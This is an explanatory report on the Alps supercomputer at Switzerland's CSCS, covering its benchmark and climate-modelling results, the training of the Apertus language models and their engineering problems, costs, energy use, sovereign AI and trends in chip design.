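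The people who compile TOP500 gave a similar explanation for the small number of newcomers in November 2026, saying that much of the new hardware was going into AI factories, meaning data centres built for AI. Epoch AI found that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) cites this figure in support of the explanation, but misreports it as total capacity growing 2.5 times every quarter, which would mean 39 times a year. Even at the correct rate, a machine that stays the same size soon becomes a small part of the total.

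### Speed on a scientific problem

Benchmarks use artificial problems so that the results are comparable. The Gordon Bell Prizes, two of which Schulthess's teams won at Oak Ridge, go to programs that do actual research. In 2024 the prize for climate modelling went to a team that had run its program on Alps and three other supercomputers. The program, a climate emulator, learns statistical patterns from existing climate simulations and generates new data with the same patterns, using much less computing than another simulation would.

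Bianco and colleagues reproduce the program's speeds, which were 0.739 exaflop/s on 7,744 GPUs of Alps and 0.976 exaflop/s on 36,100 GPUs of Frontier. Alps achieved three-quarters of Frontier's speed with about a fifth as many GPUs, although Frontier is three times as fast as Alps on HPL. The Alps run used only 72% of the machine's Grace Hopper nodes, so the full machine might have matched Frontier's speed on this program.

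This is Alps's best result on any of these measures, and it reflects the speed of its chips. Each GPU in Alps did about 95 trillion operations per second, compared with 59 trillion for the NVIDIA A100s in Italy's Leonardo and 27 trillion for the AMD GPUs in Frontier. Part of the advantage is that Alps has newer GPUs than the other two machines.

The emulator's figures, including 0.739 exaflop/s, are not comparable with TOP500 scores such as Alps's 0.435, because the emulator uses 64-bit numbers only where the result needs them and shorter ones elsewhere, a method called mixed precision. It also spends most of its time on large, dense matrices, which suit GPUs very well. A weather model, which constantly moves data between memory and processor, would reach a much lower speed on the same hardware.

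More scientists may have to write programs in this way because NVIDIA and its competitors now design their chips mainly for AI customers, who have little use for 64-bit arithmetic. CHIE-4 reflects this, with a low-precision score 24 times its 64-bit score, compared with 8 times for JUPITER. CSCS wrote in November 2026 that scientific computing "will likely need to adapt" as AI shapes the design of supercomputers.

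Operations per second are a poor measure of success for climate scientists, who care about how fine a grid they can use and how many days they can simulate in each day of real time. The climate prize for 2025 went to a team that simulated the whole globe at a resolution of 1.25 kilometres, with parts of the climate system such as the atmosphere and ocean interacting. CSCS calls this a first. The resolution is nearly as fine as that of the 1.1-kilometre forecast MeteoSwiss produces for Switzerland and its surroundings. The team used 8,192 GPUs on Alps, about three-quarters of the machine, and 20,480 on JUPITER, nearly twice as many as Alps has.

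## Training AI models on Alps and the limits of a national machine

In their 2025 slides, Bianco and colleagues, including Schulthess, state that the AI platform on Alps "performs like a dedicated" AI system with comparable hardware, meaning a system built and used only for AI. If they are right, AI developers can share a machine with other scientists without losing speed. The best test so far is the training of the language model Apertus on the platform in 2025.

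### The first Apertus

Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a programme led by EPFL and ETH Zurich that began in August 2023. According to Swisscom (2025), CSCS gave the initiative more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, and the ETH Board added funding. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so all the Grace Hopper chips in Alps would need 39 days to provide 10 million.

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in more than 1,000 languages. The developers call Apertus fully open because they published the training data and code along with the parameters. Most models described as open come with only the parameters.

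In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. The GPUs divide the work and must combine their results before the next batch can start, so one slow or broken node holds up all the others. Pre-training the two model sizes lasted from March to early August 2025, and the larger model used 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs.

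Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, measured 723 tokens per second for each GPU when 4,096 worked together. At that speed, the 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days:

15 × 10^12 ÷ (4,096 × 723) ≈ 5.1 × 10^6 seconds

They estimate that the run would realistically take about 90 days, with a third of that time lost to failures, restarts and other overheads. They put the actual consumption at around 6 million GPU-hours but call this an underestimate, because it leaves out failures and downtime. Running 4,096 GPUs for 90 days would use 8.8 million GPU-hours.

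Training the larger model took about 6.74 × 10^24 operations. Each GPU averaged 325 trillion per second, a third of its 16-bit peak, which is normal for a well-tuned program. Performance also held up at scale, with each GPU in a run on 4,096 working at about 80% of the speed it reached in a run on 32.

### The comparison with Meta

The slides support the claim by comparing Apertus, trained on 2,048 GH200 chips, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta trained on 1,856 H100s. The hardware is comparable, but Meta's run saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume after a crash, every 25 steps. Apertus saved one every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. The Meta example comes from a PyTorch post about a faster way of saving checkpoints, so Meta may have saved them unusually often to demonstrate the method.

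The comparison also leaves out the work it took to get Apertus training steadily. At first, training speed on 2,048 GPUs swung widely and the run kept restarting. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* traces much of this to storage that the AI platform shared with other users, and speeds became steadier after engineers moved the training data from disks to flash memory. Other faults were unrelated to sharing. A Linux kernel bug crashed nodes. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel validated for Alps still contained it, so the engineers built a workaround into NVIDIA's driver. On the Slingshot network, short control messages got stuck behind heavy data traffic until CSCS and its industry partners corrected the communication software.

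Some faults appeared only at large scale. In a later stage of training, programs on the same node picked network ports at random and sometimes chose the same one. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% in small runs but 78% on 256 nodes. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling, and work for the Gordon Bell Prize competed for the machine.

A company with its own AI cluster also has to deal with driver bugs and storms, but it probably has more people to do so and doesn't share storage and nodes with climate scientists. Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, including Schulthess, are more sober than the slides in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025). They write that traditional supercomputing services "alone are not sufficient" for AI researchers and that public centres have tighter resources than the leading commercial ones. Many users, for example, judged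 their programs by how much of the time a GPU was busy, which is a poor measure of how hard it was working, so CSCS developed a tool that measures the load.

So the claim holds for the speed of a run that is going well, but not for the time and effort needed to finish a run.

### Apertus 1.5 and the inference service

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released the second version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July. The developers continued training the first models, the small one on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more. Apertus can now also interpret images and sound.

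*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two network problems that closely resembled earlier ones, so engineers could solve them faster. Even so, the large model's effective speed was about 30% below its speed while running, a loss similar to that estimated for the first version. Its longest phase took 463 hours in 65 segments, so training stopped and restarted about every seven hours, either because something had failed or the time slot had ended.

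For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps, and Apertus could train only at night and on weekends. This would not have happened on a dedicated system. Sharing also meant that the Apertus team's work could cause trouble for other users. While the team was collecting images from the web, internet providers blocked one of the centre's shared addresses. Such a block had been only a risk during the first Apertus project.

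In the same month, CSCS opened an inference service, which runs trained models for users. Researchers with an account at the centre can connect their own programs to Apertus and selected other open models, and CSCS counts the computing time against their project's allocation.

Switzerland's benefit from Apertus depends partly on how good the model is. In one test with short factual questions, the large version of Apertus 1.5 gave made-up answers to about 60% of the questions, compared with 54% for the first version. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It is meant for organisations that want to know what they are building on. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents, and the Basel news outlet Bajour runs it in its newsroom. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus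 lived up to the hype?* reports at least 70 deployments outside the project, but also some disappointment.

The 2025 slides also call for aligning models to "Swiss values" so that society and small firms will adopt them. The slides do not define these values, but the Apertus developers have published a charter of principles for the model. The slides also call for "communal red-teaming", a joint search for bias, misinformation and other risks.

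### A full machine

According to the same slides, "Soon Alps will be too small for pre-training LLMs" (large language models), and pre-training takes 99% of the resources that such a model needs. In 2026 Schulthess told Netzwoche that Alps had been full practically from the start. A new supercomputer normally has spare capacity at first and fills up by the middle of its life. He attributed the difference to the AI boom and especially to Apertus.

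Running without interruption at the same speed per GPU as in the actual training run, all of Alps could have trained the large Apertus model in about 22 days. A model that needed ten times as many operations would take more than seven months, during which nobody else could use the Grace Hopper nodes. That model would still need only about a seventh of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

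Continuing to train an existing model takes less computing time than training one from scratch, but the main training runs are only part of the total. The main runs for Apertus 1.5 used about 2 million GPU-hours, while CSCS allocated 9 million to the whole project, including tests, later training stages and some related work. The developers plan Apertus 2.0 for 2027. In 2025 Schulthess expected to keep Alps for at least one or two more years, so the next version may well have to be trained on the same machine.

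### What Alps costs

Replacing Alps would be expensive. VandeVondele's January 2025 slides, *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)*, include a talk by Schulthess, who said Alps would cost CHF 400 million if CSCS had not ordered it in 2020. He did not say what CSCS paid. According to PSI, supply shortages have doubled the price of NVIDIA's chips since CSCS agreed on a price around 2022, which partly explains the figure. CSCS may therefore have settled the chip price after placing the main order.

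If the chips doubled in price and nothing else changed, CSCS must have paid at least CHF 200 million. If it paid much less, other costs have risen too, or Schulthess's estimate is too high. Either way, CSCS saved a lot of money by ordering early, and it cannot count on doing so again.

Electricity is the other large expense. Schulthess expected to need 90 gigawatt-hours in 2025, at a cost of CHF 20.7 million. This works out to an average of about 10 megawatts, at 23 centimes per kilowatt-hour. The cost equals nearly a third of what the centre spent that year. Pre-training the large Apertus model took an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, which would cost a little over CHF 1 million at the same price.

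PSI calls Alps one of the most energy-efficient supercomputers in the world, and the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by speed per watt from the compilers of TOP500, supports this. Alps drew about 7.1 megawatts during its TOP500 run and performed 61 billion operations per second for each watt. The figure is about 55 for Frontier, 53 for LUMI, 26 for Aurora and 15 for Fugaku. JUPITER, which has the same chips as Alps, is slightly better at 63. Euronews wrote of Alps and "what it lacks in energy efficiency", apparently confusing efficiency with consumption, which is certainly high.

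CSCS's expected electricity consumption is still small on a national scale. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland’s power grid keep up with its data centres?* cites an estimate that Switzerland will need another 4.6 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 to supply its data centres. CSCS is expected to use 2% of that amount. In the same article, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch CH, which examines the social effects of algorithms, complains that data centre operators publish no data on their consumption. CSCS is more open about its consumption than most operators.

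### Sovereign but not autonomous

In April 2026 Schulthess divided sovereign AI into four dimensions:

- Infrastructure means control of data centres, hardware and software.
- Data sovereignty means storing and processing data, and training on it, under the law that applies.
- Model sovereignty means developing and training local models.
- Operational control means keeping the authority to run and govern the systems.

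Schulthess distinguishes sovereignty from autonomy, presumably meaning that an autonomous country would not need anyone else's technology. The four dimensions require less, since a centre can control a computer without being able to build one.

Alps does well on three of them. Switzerland has its own model, Apertus, and CSCS decides who uses the machine and for what. In *LLM Inference API Service*, CSCS promises not to record users' questions or the answers, and to keep data on infrastructure it controls.

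Infrastructure is harder because the chips are American. CSCS owns them and can keep using them whatever NVIDIA does, but NVIDIA decides when new ones arrive and, as far as shortages allow, what they cost. The centre also depends on its suppliers for repairs. One defect left old file data in GPU memory, so training jobs ran out of space. CSCS could clear the memory before each job, but it had to wait for a new NVIDIA driver to fix the problem fully.

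Engineers did not have to wait when they could change the software themselves, as with the Linux bug. This is a good argument for Schulthess's advice at the end of his April talk to invest in open-source software and models and to "collaborate on data & infrastructure". CSCS plans to follow this advice in 2027 by moving to OpenCHAMI, which will reduce its dependence on HPE but not on NVIDIA.

His proposal to compute abroad tests the definition further. In early 2024 he said Switzerland would never run data centres on the scale of Microsoft's or Google's, which draw hundreds of megawatts, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*. He wanted Switzerland to keep innovative pilot projects at home and help build large capacity in Finland, Norway and Sweden, where hydroelectric plants far from cities already supply mines and paper mills.

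He sees LUMI as an example to follow. Ten countries set up the supercomputer in a former paper factory in Finland that already had power and cooling. Swiss scientists have done well there. One astrophysics team won 22 million GPU-hours, which VandeVondele calls the largest allocation in Europe, although LUMI's GPUs are slower than those in Alps.

A Swiss share of a Finnish machine would give Switzerland computing capacity but only partial control. Finnish and EU law would apply in the building, and the partners would have to agree on how to schedule computing time. Schulthess had already experienced the political risk with LUMI. He said Switzerland could "no longer play [its] full part" in that project after it broke off talks on a framework agreement with the EU, because the EU controls the umbrella organisation. The proposal makes sense for open research such as astrophysics, where a delay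 is annoying but not dangerous. It would be poorly suited to confidential government data, which is one of the uses for which the developers recommend Apertus.

In May 2026 the Swiss Science Council (2026), which advises the government, recommended a national strategy for AI infrastructure. It proposed linked levels of computing, from regional centres to international machines, so that researchers could move easily between them. This system could include both Alps and a successor to LUMI. The council also wants an independent board to direct the system's development, and long-term funding, because short projects cannot build lasting capacity. If the government agrees, Schulthess and ETH Zurich would have less say over what follows Alps.

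Swissinfo reports that many in Switzerland think true AI sovereignty is still out of reach. Switzerland already has some by Schulthess's definition, but he chose a definition that a small country can meet.

### Chips for AI and chips for simulation

Even with enough money, CSCS may not be able to buy another machine that suits both simulation and AI as well as Alps does. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon argue in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (2026) that the rise of generative AI is reshaping the hardware available to science, and CSCS expects that scientific computing will have to adapt. For example, according to TechBriefly (2026), NVIDIA's new Rubin chip can do 33 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations per second, one trillion fewer than the four-year-old H100.

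NVIDIA's answer is to imitate 64-bit arithmetic in software. A program splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies the pieces on the units built for AI, and adds up the results. TechBriefly reports that Rubin can reach up to 200 trillion operations per second this way, but only when multiplying matrices, and that AMD doubts the method's value in real applications. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *AI Accelerators Deliver Accurate Models for Challenging Quantum Chemistry Calculations* (2026), however, describes accurate results with the method in quantum chemistry, which relies heavily on matrix multiplication.

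NVIDIA acknowledges, however, that in most simulations only certain steps can currently use the AI units, and that these steps often take up little of the running time. Weather models would gain little from the method, but slow 64-bit arithmetic may not hold them back much, since memory speed limits them more and AI customers want faster memory too.

AMD is instead developing separate chips for simulation and AI. heise online's *Back to basics* reports that the simulation chip, the MI430X, should exceed 200 trillion 64-bit operations per second in hardware. AMD's previous top model, which served both purposes, reached 78.6 trillion.

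If other manufacturers do the same, CSCS could still connect both kinds of chip to one network and give each community its own cluster, as it does with the five kinds of node in Alps. But it would gain much less from lending simulation nodes to AI developers before a deadline, or AI nodes to climate scientists for a record run. Such lending helped Apertus meet its release date.
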